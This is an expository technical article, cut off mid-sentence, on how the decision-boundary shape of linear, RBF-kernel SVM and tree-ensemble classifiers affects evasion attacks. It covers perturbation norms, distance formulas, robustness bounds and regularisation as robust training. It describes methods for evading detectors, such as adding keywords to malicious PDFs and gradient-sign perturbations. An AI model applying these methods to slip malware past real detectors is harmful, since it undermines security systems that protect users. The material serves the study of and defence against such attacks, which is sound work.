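# How the shape of a decision function affects evasion: linear, RBF-kernel and tree classifiers

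## The evasion problem and the three kinds of boundary

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. The attack takes place at test time and leaves the classifier unchanged. For example, a spammer might respell a telltale word so that a filter no longer matches it, or a malware author might pad a harmful file with harmless content. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known instances to 1988 and the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. Research on these attacks expanded after 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker could compute such changes by following the gradient of a model's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest.

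A classifier's boundary is the surface that divides the inputs it accepts from those it rejects. Its shape partly determines how much an attacker has to change an input, and where. The boundary of a linear classifier is a plane. The boundary of a support vector machine with an RBF kernel is curved and can close on itself, and that of an ensemble of decision trees consists of the faces of axis-aligned boxes.

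### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

In the simplest case, a classifier is a function that sorts inputs into two classes, here malicious and legitimate. It works on features, which are numbers that describe the input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files whose features are keyword counts. Keywords in a PDF specify the type of each embedded object, such as a script, and the training files contained about a hundred different keywords. Each file thus becomes a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d) with one count per keyword, which is a point in a d-dimensional feature space.

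The classifier labels a point x by computing a score g(x), where g is its decision function. It classifies the file as malicious if g(x) ≥ 0 and as legitimate if g(x) < 0. The decision boundary is the set of points where g(x) = 0. Whoever runs the detector can shift this boundary by adding a positive constant to g, which catches more malware but also causes more false alarms.

The attacker starts from a malicious file x with g(x) ≥ 0 and looks for an altered x′ with g(x′) < 0, but only some changes are possible. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, whereas the format makes it easy to append a new version with more objects, so Biggio and colleagues let keyword counts increase but never decrease. Attacks from domains with continuous data often violate such constraints, and NIST cites two studies of security applications in which they produced infeasible examples. Distances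 in feature space therefore describe what an attacker could do without these constraints, and a real file may be harder to move across the boundary.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

One way to pose the problem is to ask for the cheapest successful change. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write it as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to x′ having a different label from x,

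where d is some measure of distance. The size of the solution is the minimal perturbation of x. Biggio and colleagues instead fix a budget d_max and look for the most convincing evasion within it:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

Exact solutions to the two problems give the same answer on whether the label can flip within the budget, since some x′ within d_max crosses the boundary if and only if the minimal perturbation is no larger than d_max. The solutions can differ in how far past the boundary the attacker gets. Suppose that with detector A, two added keywords bring a file's score down to −0.1, and further additions do not lower it. With detector B, the attacker needs four additions to get below zero, but six bring the score to −3. B is the safer detector as measured by minimal perturbation. But if the attacker has a budget of six additions and the operator lowers the threshold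 from 0 to −0.5, A catches the file whatever the attacker adds, while B still misses it.

Biggio and colleagues prefer the second form because a small adjustment of the threshold undoes an attack that only just crosses the boundary. Another reason to prefer it is that attackers often lack access to the target and have to work on a surrogate, an imitation they train themselves. The surrogate's boundary will differ slightly from the target's, so a point that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, concludes that minimal perturbations are suited to studying a classifier's sensitivity, and high-confidence attacks to testing its security. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two forms as opposite ends of one trade-off, in which a more confident error requires a larger change.

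The argument for confidence is limited, however, because scores have no common unit. Multiplying g by ten leaves every label the same but makes every evasion seem ten times as confident. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 also adds a different number of false alarms in A than in B. Classifiers therefore have to be compared by their labels, with each threshold set to allow the same rate of false alarms. The minimal perturbation is the more natural quantity for describing the geometry of boundaries, because it is a distance.

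### The size of a change

Both forms need a way to measure the change δ = x′ − x. Suppose one attacker adds three copies of one keyword and four of another and leaves two keywords alone, so that δ = (3, 0, 4, 0), while another attacker adds two copies of each. The four usual norms give:

| Norm | What it measures | (3, 0, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 4 |
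| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 8 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes (Euclidean length) | 5 | 4 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 | 2 |

(L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but it is still called one.) The concentrated change is smaller under L0 and L1, and the spread-out change is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. Attacks that limit L0 or L1 are therefore called sparse attacks, and those that limit L2 or L-infinity are called dense attacks.

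Except for L0, these labels describe a tendency. An L1 budget of 4 allows a change of 4 to one feature or of 1 to each of four features. The total is the same, so the attacker usually does best to change only the feature that lowers the score most. An L2 budget of 4 allows a change of 4 to one feature or of 2 to each of four features. The second option gives a total change of 8, so spreading the change tends to lower the score more. Under an L-infinity budget of 4, every feature can change by 4 at once, so the attacker has little reason to leave any feature unchanged.

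Which limit is realistic depends on the material. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) explains that a spammer wants to change as few words as possible, while someone altering an image prefers small changes to many pixels, which look like a slight blur, over large changes to a few, which show up as salt-and-pepper noise. For PDFs, the L1 distance is the number of keywords added, so attacks are sparse. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model robust to dense changes may be substantially weaker against sparse ones, which the available benchmarks leave out.

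Some detectors record only whether a feature is present, as 0 or 1. Each changed feature then changes by exactly 1, so the number of changed features (L0), the sum of absolute changes (L1) and the sum of squared changes (squared L2) are equal. If an attacker flips nine features out of a hundred, all three equal 9. L-infinity, the largest single change, equals 1 whether the attacker flips one feature or all hundred. A limit on L-infinity therefore either forbids every change or permits all of them, and the minimal perturbation under it is trivially 1, as Kantchelian and colleagues point out. Experiments on binary data can thus show how well a classifier resists sparse attacks, but they reveal hardly anything about how well it resists dense ones.

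### Three decision functions

A toy detector with two features, the number of scripts in a file (x₁) and the number of comments (x₂), illustrates the problem. Its feature space is a plane, g assigns a height to each point on it, and the boundary is the line where that height crosses zero. The attacker starts with a malicious file that has three scripts and one comment, (3, 1).

**Linear classifiers.** The score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

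g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

For a linear classifier with two features, the graph of the score is a tilted plane and the boundary is a straight line. With more features, the boundary is a hyperplane. If g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, the file at (3, 1) scores 4. Each added comment raises x₂ by 1 and so lowers the score by 1, wherever the file lies. The fifth comment brings the score to −1, and the file passes as legitimate. The next section derives a simple formula for the distance from a point to such a boundary.

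**RBF-kernel SVMs.** A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes of training points, with a penalty for points that violate the margin. In its basic form it is linear. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points, makes it curved:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

The sum runs over the training points xᵢ, with yᵢ = +1 for malicious points and −1 for legitimate ones. Training sets the coefficients αᵢ, which are never negative, and the points with αᵢ > 0 are the support vectors. The exponential is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel. It equals 1 at the training point and falls towards zero with distance, faster for larger γ. At distance 2, it is about 0.02 when γ = 1 and 0.67 when γ = 0.1. In the landscape, each malicious support vector adds a round hill and each legitimate one a round hollow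 to level ground of height b. The boundary runs between them and may close into a ring around one class, in which case it matters a good deal for evasion which class is inside.

**Tree ensembles.** A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, as in "x₂ < 3". The answers lead to a leaf, and the leaf holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees:

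g(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_m(x).

Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to reduce the errors of the sum so far. A random forest grows each tree on a different random resample of the training data and takes a vote, which fits the same formula if a vote for "malicious" counts as +1 and a vote for "legitimate" as −1. Suppose there are two trees. The first gives +1 if the file has at least one script and −1 otherwise; the second gives +0.5 if x₂ < 3 and −1.5 otherwise. The file at (3, 1) scores 1.5. Adding one comment leaves the score unchanged, and adding a second lowers it to −0.5. The score is constant within each region and jumps between regions, so the boundary is made up of horizontal and vertical segments. A gradient attack has no slope to follow almost everywhere, but a search through the regions can find the nearest evasion exactly.

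### How to measure robustness

The minimal perturbation belongs to a single input, so a statement about a whole classifier needs a summary over many inputs. The median minimal perturbation is one: as Cinà and colleagues put it, this is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Another is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker may use a given budget ε. Scionis and colleagues define it through the minimal perturbations δ* of the N test inputs:

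robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with ‖δ*‖ > ε) / N,

where an input that the classifier gets wrong from the start has a minimal perturbation of zero. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, and as ε grows it traces a falling curve.

A single point on the curve can mislead. Suppose the minimal perturbations for five test inputs are 1, 2, 2, 6 and 9 for classifier P, and 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 for classifier Q. The medians are 2 and 3, which favours Q. At a budget of 2, Q withstands attacks on all five inputs and P on only two. At a budget of 5, P still withstands attacks on two, but Q on none. Such crossings occur in practice. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the customary L-infinity budget, all ten of the photograph-classifying neural networks they compared shifted by at least two places in the ranking. Obtaining the full curve need not take much more computation. As *Adversarial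 Pruning* (2024) points out, one run of an attack that looks for minimal perturbations gives the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget.

Security papers more often plot the detection rate, the share of malicious inputs that the detector still flags, against the budget. Russu sets the threshold so that 1% of legitimate inputs raise a false alarm. Biggio and colleagues allow 0.5% and instead plot the share of malware missed, for budgets from 0 to 50 added keywords. Fixing the false-alarm rate is necessary because a detector that flagged every file would otherwise look perfectly robust.

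All these figures depend on minimal perturbations, which for many classifiers nobody can compute exactly. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 5 proves that the minimal perturbation is at most 5, but a failed attack proves nothing unless its search ruled out every change within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack inflates it. Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact minima for linear and tree models with an optimisation solver, but for an RBF-kernel SVM they used the best evasions that a gradient or coordinate search found. The SVM's true minima may be smaller than their figures, so comparing the two sets of numbers favours the SVM.

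Researchers have many times wrongly trusted a defence because an attack on it failed, and NIST describes a history of defences that held against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. An early case involves malicious PDF detectors, the example used here. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion strategy they could conceive had worked for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against an RBF-kernel SVM, and they suggested that the classifier's nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio and Roli reject this inference because the attack was in effect one for linear classifiers, so its failure against a curved boundary was no evidence about attacks that take the curve into account. Biggio and colleagues then followed the gradient of g and evaded RBF-kernel SVMs as well, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

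## Linear boundaries: one direction of attack works everywhere

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the minimal perturbation under L1, L2 or L-infinity without a search. Because the boundary is a plane, the formula gives a direction of change that works on every input, and an attacker who keeps going in that direction after crossing the boundary stays on the legitimate side.

### The distance to a plane

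If an attacker adds δ to an input x, the score of a linear classifier changes by w·δ, whatever x is:

g(x + δ) = w·(x + δ) + b = g(x) + w·δ.

To bring a malicious input down to the boundary, the attacker needs w·δ = −g(x). What remains to be found is how large a drop in score a change of a given size can buy. The answer is the dual norm of w, which Russu defines as the largest value of w·z over all changes z of size at most 1. A change of size s can lower the score by at most s times the dual norm, and some change of that size achieves it. The minimal perturbation is therefore

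|g(x)| / ‖w‖_dual.

(A score of exactly zero still counts as malicious, so a real attacker has to go a hair further.)

Each of the three norms has a simple dual. Under L1, the best attack changes only the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value, and that value, ‖w‖∞, is the dual norm. Under L-infinity, the best attack changes every feature, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. L2 is its own dual, and the best change points straight against w. Suppose that w = (4, 3) and g(x) = 5:

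| Norm of the attack | Dual norm of w | Minimal perturbation | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest weight = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (−1.25, 0) |
| L2 | √(16 + 9) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| L-infinity | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) |

Each of these changes lowers the score by exactly 5. Rescaling g changes the score but not the distance, because the dual norm changes by the same factor. L0 is a degenerate case. If features can take any value, changing one feature with a non-zero weight is always enough to cross the boundary, so limiting the number of changed features gives no protection.

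### The same direction for every input

The gradient of a linear score is w at every point, so the best direction of attack is the same for every malicious file, and only the length differs. With w = (4, 3), three files that score 1, 5 and 12 lie at L2 distances of 0.2, 1 and 2.4 from the boundary, all in the direction (−0.8, −0.6). An attacker who applies the same change to all three, slightly longer than 2.4 in that direction, gets them all past the detector.

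Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. They then moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down according to the sign of its weight. For a linear model, this is the most damaging change that an L-infinity budget allows. The error rate rose to 99%. Every 3 received the same pattern of changes, and every 7 received the reverse pattern.

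The attacker does not need to know w exactly either. Using a direction at an angle θ to the best one increases the required L2 length by a factor of 1/cos θ, which is only 2 at 60 degrees. A surrogate trained on similar data will usually learn similar weights and so provide a usable direction. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly proposed that attacks transfer between neural networks because the networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. They used one deep network to make altered digits. When both it and a linear classifier got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which scores inputs by their closeness to learned centres, agreed with the deep network on 54.3% of the errors the two shared. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain all of the transfer.

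Training can change w but cannot remove the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model, unlike a curved function, cannot be flat around each training point and still give different points different scores.

### A legitimate side without an end

Once across the boundary, the attacker can keep going. Moving a distance t against w gives

g(x − t w/‖w‖₂) = g(x) − t‖w‖₂,

which falls without limit. With w = (4, 3), the file that scored 5 scores 0 after one unit of movement and −45 after ten. A larger budget thus always buys a more confident evasion, and an operator who lowers the threshold only makes the attacker walk further.

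By then the file may not resemble any legitimate file. Russu distinguishes two reasons why evasion can succeed. If the attacker has to imitate legitimate samples closely and succeeds, the features are at fault because they don't separate the two classes. If the attacker only has to move far away from the known malicious samples, the classification algorithm is at fault. A linear classifier is vulnerable to the second kind of attack because it labels everything on one side of a plane as legitimate.

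Linear models extrapolate freely, even to pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 noise images to a linear classifier for the ten digits. It assigned a probability above one half to some digit in 59.8% of cases, with an average confidence of 70.8%. Their RBF network never assigned any digit a probability above one half.

Bounds on feature values can stop the attacker, and Russu recommends them for this reason. In the earlier example, the toy detector g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 scores a file with three scripts and one comment. If the detector counts at most five comments, however many the file contains, adding comments can lower the score only to 6 − 5 − 1 = 0, so the file is still classified as malicious. With a cap of six, the score can reach −1 and the file passes. In general, if the attacker can only increase features and feature j cannot exceed u_j, the largest possible drop in score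 is the sum of |w_j|(u_j − x_j) over the features with negative weights. If a malicious file's score is at least that large, the attacker cannot evade detection with any budget.

Bounds that do not prevent an attack can still force the attacker to make a larger change. If the first feature in the example with w = (4, 3) can fall by only 1, the L1 attacker has to lower the score by the last point using the second feature, and the total change rises from 1.25 to 1.33. But a cap discards information, since the toy detector can no longer distinguish a file with five comments from one with fifty. Caps also protect less as the number of features grows, because the attacker can combine the drops available in each feature.

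### The argument from dimension

That addition is the core of the best-known explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that a model gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to them because the networks are too linear. Researchers who first found these examples in neural networks had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear.

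They start from the precision of the data. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes of that size. A linear classifier cannot ignore them if they all push the same way. If every feature changes by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score shifts by

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where n is the number of features and m the average size of a weight. The largest single change stays at ε however many features there are, while the shift grows in proportion to n. With weights of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.1 for a hundred features and 10 for ten thousand.

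Goodfellow and colleagues then extended the argument to neural networks. Designers build these networks from nearly linear parts because that makes them easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an input, a single step along the sign of its gradient should fool it. On MNIST, such a step, with the same per-pixel change of 0.25, gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4%. In one example, a change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to fool GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier. They concluded that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples.

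### The boundary-tilting reply

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that although the attacker's shift grows with n, so does the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome, provided that the new features carry as much signal as the old ones. The difficulty of the attack depends on the ratio |g(x)|/‖w‖₁, which can stay constant as n grows.

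They tested the point by enlarging the images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by about fifty. A linear SVM made 2.7% errors at both sizes. The L2 change needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31. Spread over all the pixels, these are typical changes of 0.16 per pixel in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, so the changes were about equally visible at both sizes.

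They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black (0) in one class and all white (1) in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. With a weight of 1 on each of the 5,000 right-hand pixels and b = −2500, a white image scores 2500 and ‖w‖₁ is 5000. The L-infinity distance to the boundary is therefore 2500/5000 = 0.5, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey. At twice the resolution, the score and ‖w‖₁ both quadruple, and the distance is still 0.5.

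Tanay and Griffin instead attribute this vulnerability to the angle of the boundary. Real data barely vary in some directions. A classifier can put a large weight on such a direction and still label almost every real input the same way, but this tilts the boundary until it lies close to the data. Suppose malicious files sit at (1, 0) and legitimate ones at (−1, 0), and the second feature is always zero in practice. The scores g(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ label every real file identically. However, a malicious file is at an L2 distance of 1 from the first boundary and only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second, which an attacker can reach mostly by changing x₂.

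They propose measuring this by the deviation angle, the angle between w and the line joining the means of the two classes. This angle can be very large with almost no loss of accuracy. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes 0.2% of the labels.

Their experiments with digits show that ordinary training can produce such tilts. When they raised the SVM's penalty for training errors over six orders of magnitude, the deviation angle went from about 4 degrees at the lowest penalty to about 83 degrees at the highest. Test error was lowest in between, so some tilt improves accuracy, but tilt beyond that point only overfits the training sample. Preprocessing can have the same effect. They also trained an SVM on data rescaled to have equal variance in all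 directions, which magnifies the directions that hardly vary. It misclassified only 1.5% of the test digits, but a change of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter a label.

### What each argument establishes

The black-and-white task shows that linearity and high dimension are not enough to make a classifier fragile. The formula ε‖w‖₁ is correct, but it implies fragility only if the scores grow more slowly than ‖w‖₁ as the number of features n increases. This can easily happen when the features' contributions to the score partly cancel, as random numbers of either sign do. Their sum then grows roughly like √n while ‖w‖₁ grows like n, so the L-infinity distance to the boundary shrinks like 1/√n. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly treats high dimension as a potential cause of fragility, and gives misalignment between the classifier and the true rule as another.

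Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, bring the two conditions into one theorem. They assume that a linear rule with weights w_true determines the real classes, and they count an attack as consistent only if it leaves the true score unchanged. The attacker can then use only the part of w that is perpendicular to w_true. Under L2, a consistent attack of size ε exists if and only if

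ε‖w_perp‖₂ ≥ |g(x)|,

where w_perp is that perpendicular part. If the classifier has found the true direction, w_perp is zero and no such attack exists, as in the black-and-white task. In the tilting example, the true weights are (1, 0), the classifier's are (1, 10), and w_perp is (0, 10), so a change of 0.1 reaches the boundary. The toy PDF detector is another case. If only scripts make a file harmful, its weight on comments is pure misalignment, and the attacker exploits exactly that.

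The harm from a given misalignment also depends on dimension. Vilucchio and colleagues study data whose overall length stays fixed as features are added, so that scores keep a constant spread while the weight vector gets longer. Then, for typical imperfectly aligned weights, the probability that a fixed L2 budget allows a consistent attack approaches one as dimension grows, though sparse weights can behave differently. They also find that misaligned weight does more harm in directions where the data vary little, as the tilting account predicts. More data reduces the misalignment, but in their main setting even the best possible estimator keeps some of it with finite data.

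The enlarged digits do not prove that higher dimension is harmless, because Tanay and Griffin created the extra pixels by interpolation. Each one repeated its neighbours' signal, which favours the classifier. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank detailed photographs to several sizes. They trained deep networks on each size and measured the mean squared change per pixel that fooled them on 90% of the images. Higher resolution made these networks easier to fool. For one network hardened against attack, on photographs of seeds, the measure fell from 0.000242 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 × 400, so the typical change per pixel fell by more than half. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks, and the result is only indirect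 evidence about linear boundaries.

For deep networks, the tilting account was a conjecture that Tanay and Griffin based on the similar look of the perturbations. Recent work on networks keeps parts of both accounts. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes the possibility of gradient attacks to linearity, and a model's vulnerability to which directions it is sensitive to. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) focuses less on the number of input features than on the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class, which training can reduce. For a linear classifier, the distance formula already contains both elements, since the weights set the direction of the attack and |g(x)|/‖w‖_dual is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

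### A limit on every linear classifier

Careful training can avoid tilting the boundary needlessly, but the data limit how robust the classifier can become. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived an upper bound on the average L2 distance between the inputs and the boundary.

The derivation is short if the classes are equally large and the classifier makes no errors. Every malicious input is then at a distance of g(x)/‖w‖₂ and every legitimate one at −g(x)/‖w‖₂. Averaging over both classes cancels b and leaves only the class means μ₊ (malicious) and μ₋ (legitimate):

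average distance = ½ w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖w‖₂ = ½ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ cos θ ≤ ½ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂.

Here θ is the deviation angle of Tanay and Griffin, so tilting the boundary multiplies the average distance by cos θ. The right-hand side depends only on the data, not on w, so the limit holds for every error-free linear classifier on the task, however it was trained. The same steps work for the other norms. For example, the average L1 distance is at most half the L1 distance between the means.

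With errors, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for equally large classes and b = 0 is

average distance ≤ ½ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 2MR,

where R is the error rate and M the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the data. The second term is needed because an input deep on the wrong side also counts as far from the boundary. A linear classifier can therefore exceed the first term only by making mistakes. For unequal classes or a non-zero b, the theorem has a similar but looser form.

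Their example shows how low the ceiling can be. One class consists of small square images with a vertical line, the other of images with a horizontal line, and the vertical images are very slightly brighter. Averaged over all positions of the line, the two classes differ only in brightness, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly only by adding up the pixels. In images of 2 × 2 pixels whose brightness is shifted by 0.05 up or down, the ceiling is 0.1, and the best linear classifier reaches it. A quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line has a boundary 0.71 away. Both classifiers have perfect accuracy, so a test on unaltered images would not reveal this difference.

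Real images are closer to this example than to the black-and-white task, where the means are so far apart that the ceiling is about 35. For handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled to unit length, Fawzi and colleagues computed a class-means term of 0.14, although the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the figures were 0.06 and 0.39. Each percentage point of error raises the ceiling by at most 0.02 when b = 0. A linear classifier on such data will therefore be easy to evade on average, and making evasion harder requires a nonlinear classifier or features that move the class means apart. The bound limits only the average distance to the boundary, so a few inputs may be far from it while most are near.

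### Random noise is a poor test

A plane can be close in one direction and still very hard to hit by chance. A random change of length r has a component of only about r/√d along w, where d is the number of features, so it has to be roughly √d times as long as the best attack to reach the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues made this precise. Let the random change be as long as possible while flipping the label with a probability of at most p, where p is below 1/12. On average, its length then lies between

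√d / √(2 ln(2/p)) and √d / √(1 − 12p)

times the minimal perturbation. With 2,500 features and p = 0.01, that is between 15 and 53 times.

This gap can widen as features are added without attacks getting easier. In the example with the lines, Fawzi and colleagues kept the adversarial distance at 0.1 by adjusting the brightness, so the gap widened only because the tolerance to random noise grew. A linear detector can therefore withstand a lot of accidental corruption and still fail against a small deliberate change. Adding noise in training did little to protect the one deep network on which Goodfellow and colleagues tried it. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits when trained without noise. When trained with random changes as large as the attack's, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

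## Linear weights under sparse and dense attacks

A linear classifier's boundary can be far from a malicious file under one norm and close under another, depending on how the classifier spreads its weights over the features. Training can control this spread.

### Same length, different distances

Suppose that two detectors with four features both give a file a score of 2. One has the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and the other (1, 1, 1, 1). Dividing the score by the dual norm of the weights gives the distance to each boundary:

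| Norm of the attack | w = (2, 0, 0, 0) | w = (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 |
| L2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| L-infinity | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Lowering the first feature by 1 is the best attack on the first detector under all three norms. The second detector weights all four features equally, so a sparse attacker needs a total change of 2, while a dense attacker can lower every feature by only 0.5. The L2 distance is the same for both detectors because both weight vectors have length 2.

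If the L2 length of the weight vector is fixed, replacing a single non-zero weight with d equal weights multiplies the L1 distance to the decision boundary by √d and divides the L-infinity distance by √d. For 10,000 features, √d is 100.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights by

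E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞),

which is 1/d if only one weight differs from zero and 1 if all weights have the same absolute value. Multiplied by d, it is also the ratio of a file's L1 distance to its L-infinity distance. In the example, the ratio is 1 for the first detector and 4 for the second.

The example holds the score fixed, but in practice changing the weights also changes the scores. Putting weight on features that do not separate the classes tilts the boundary towards the data, so training has to balance spreading the weights against fitting the data.

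### Robust training as regularisation

Training usually strikes this balance through regularisation, which adds to the training error a penalty on the size of the weights. An SVM measures the error on a training point with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y g(x)), where y is the point's label, +1 or −1. The loss is zero if y g(x) is at least 1, and otherwise equals the amount by which y g(x) falls below 1.

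The usual reason for the penalty is that it limits overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also amounts to training against an adversary. Let the adversary disturb each training point xᵢ by δᵢ, with the sizes of all the disturbances adding up to at most c. Then

largest possible total loss = c‖w‖_dual + total loss on the undisturbed points.

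Minimising the worst case on the left is therefore the same problem as minimising the regularised loss on the right.

The proof has two steps. First, a disturbance of size s changes a point's score by at most s‖w‖_dual, so it raises the loss by at most that amount, and all the disturbances together add at most c‖w‖_dual. Second, the adversary can reach this limit if some point is already on the wrong side of the boundary, because the loss there rises one for one with the shortfall. Suppose c = 1, the dual norm is 2, and three points have losses of 0, 0.4 and 1.5. Using the whole budget on the third point raises the total loss from 1.9 to 3.9, the most that any division of the budget can achieve. Using it on the first point could waste part of it, because that point's margin may have to shrink before its loss starts to rise.

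The result requires the hinge loss and training data that no plane separates perfectly, so that at least one point is on the wrong side whatever the weights. If a plane can separate the data, the regularised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. Demontis and colleagues call the conditions mild, but separable data are common when features outnumber training points. Their own digit experiment used 500 training images of 784 pixels each.

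The adversary must also share one budget among all the training points. An evasion attacker faces no such restriction and can spend a full budget on every file. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as too pessimistic for noise, since m points with a budget of c each allow a total disturbance of mc. For evasion, however, they are the more natural model. With a budget of ε per point, the worst-case loss on a point is

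max(0, 1 − y g(x) + ε‖w‖_dual).

The same norm of w now appears inside the loss, so it has no effect on points far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The theorem therefore shows which norm to penalise, but an SVM trained with that penalty has no guarantee against an attacker who can change every file.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

Training should penalise the dual of the norm used to measure the attack: the L-infinity norm of the weights for L1 attacks, the L2 norm for L2 attacks, and the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks. The standard SVM already matches dense L2 attacks, because penalising the squared L2 norm leads to the same solutions as penalising the L2 norm with a different constant.

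The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest weight, so raising the smaller weights to the same size does not increase the penalty. A strong L-infinity penalty therefore tends to make the weights equal in absolute value. Earlier work on spam filters had recommended evenly spread weights as a rule of thumb, and the pairing of this penalty with L1 attacks gives a reason for it. An L1 penalty instead sets many weights to exactly zero.

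Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, studied training with a separate budget for each point. They derived the error of linear classifiers on Gaussian data with many features and checked the results in simulations with 1,000 features. Under L-infinity attacks, the L1 penalty gave a lower error than the L2 penalty when the budget was large and training data were scarce. The best penalty moved smoothly from L2 to L1 as the budget grew, with something in between best for moderate attacks. The matching norm is therefore a good choice against strong attacks, but not necessarily against weak ones. Their results for these norms don't cover L1 attacks, so support for the L-infinity penalty comes from the distance formula and experiments.

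### Unequal costs for errors

The theorem treats both classes alike, but an evasion attacker changes only malicious files. Russu cites a result by Katsumata and Takeda that allows for disturbances of different sizes by changing the penalty for an error on each training point. An SVM can apply this by penalizing missed malware and false alarms differently. A higher penalty for missed malware pushes the boundary away from the malicious files and towards the legitimate ones.

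In the four-feature example, suppose the boundary moves so that every score rises by 1. The malicious file now scores 3, and its L1 distance rises from 1 to 1.5 for the first detector and from 2 to 3 for the second. But every legitimate file that previously scored between −1 and 0 now causes a false alarm. If the operator resets the threshold to restore the old false-alarm rate, the gain disappears. Weighting missed detections and false alarms unequally can make a lasting difference only if it also changes the direction of w.

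### Storage limits and the octagonal penalty

Replacing the SVM's usual penalty by ‖w‖∞ gives the infinity-norm SVM:

minimise ‖w‖∞ + C × (total hinge loss).

A standard linear-programming solver can handle this problem, but its solution gives nearly every feature a non-zero weight. The detector then has to store all these weights and, for every file, compute the corresponding features. Linear classifiers are popular on phones and embedded devices because they use little memory and processing time. Sparse weights suit these devices better, but they are the easiest to evade by changing a few features.

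As a compromise, Demontis and colleagues propose the octagonal penalty,

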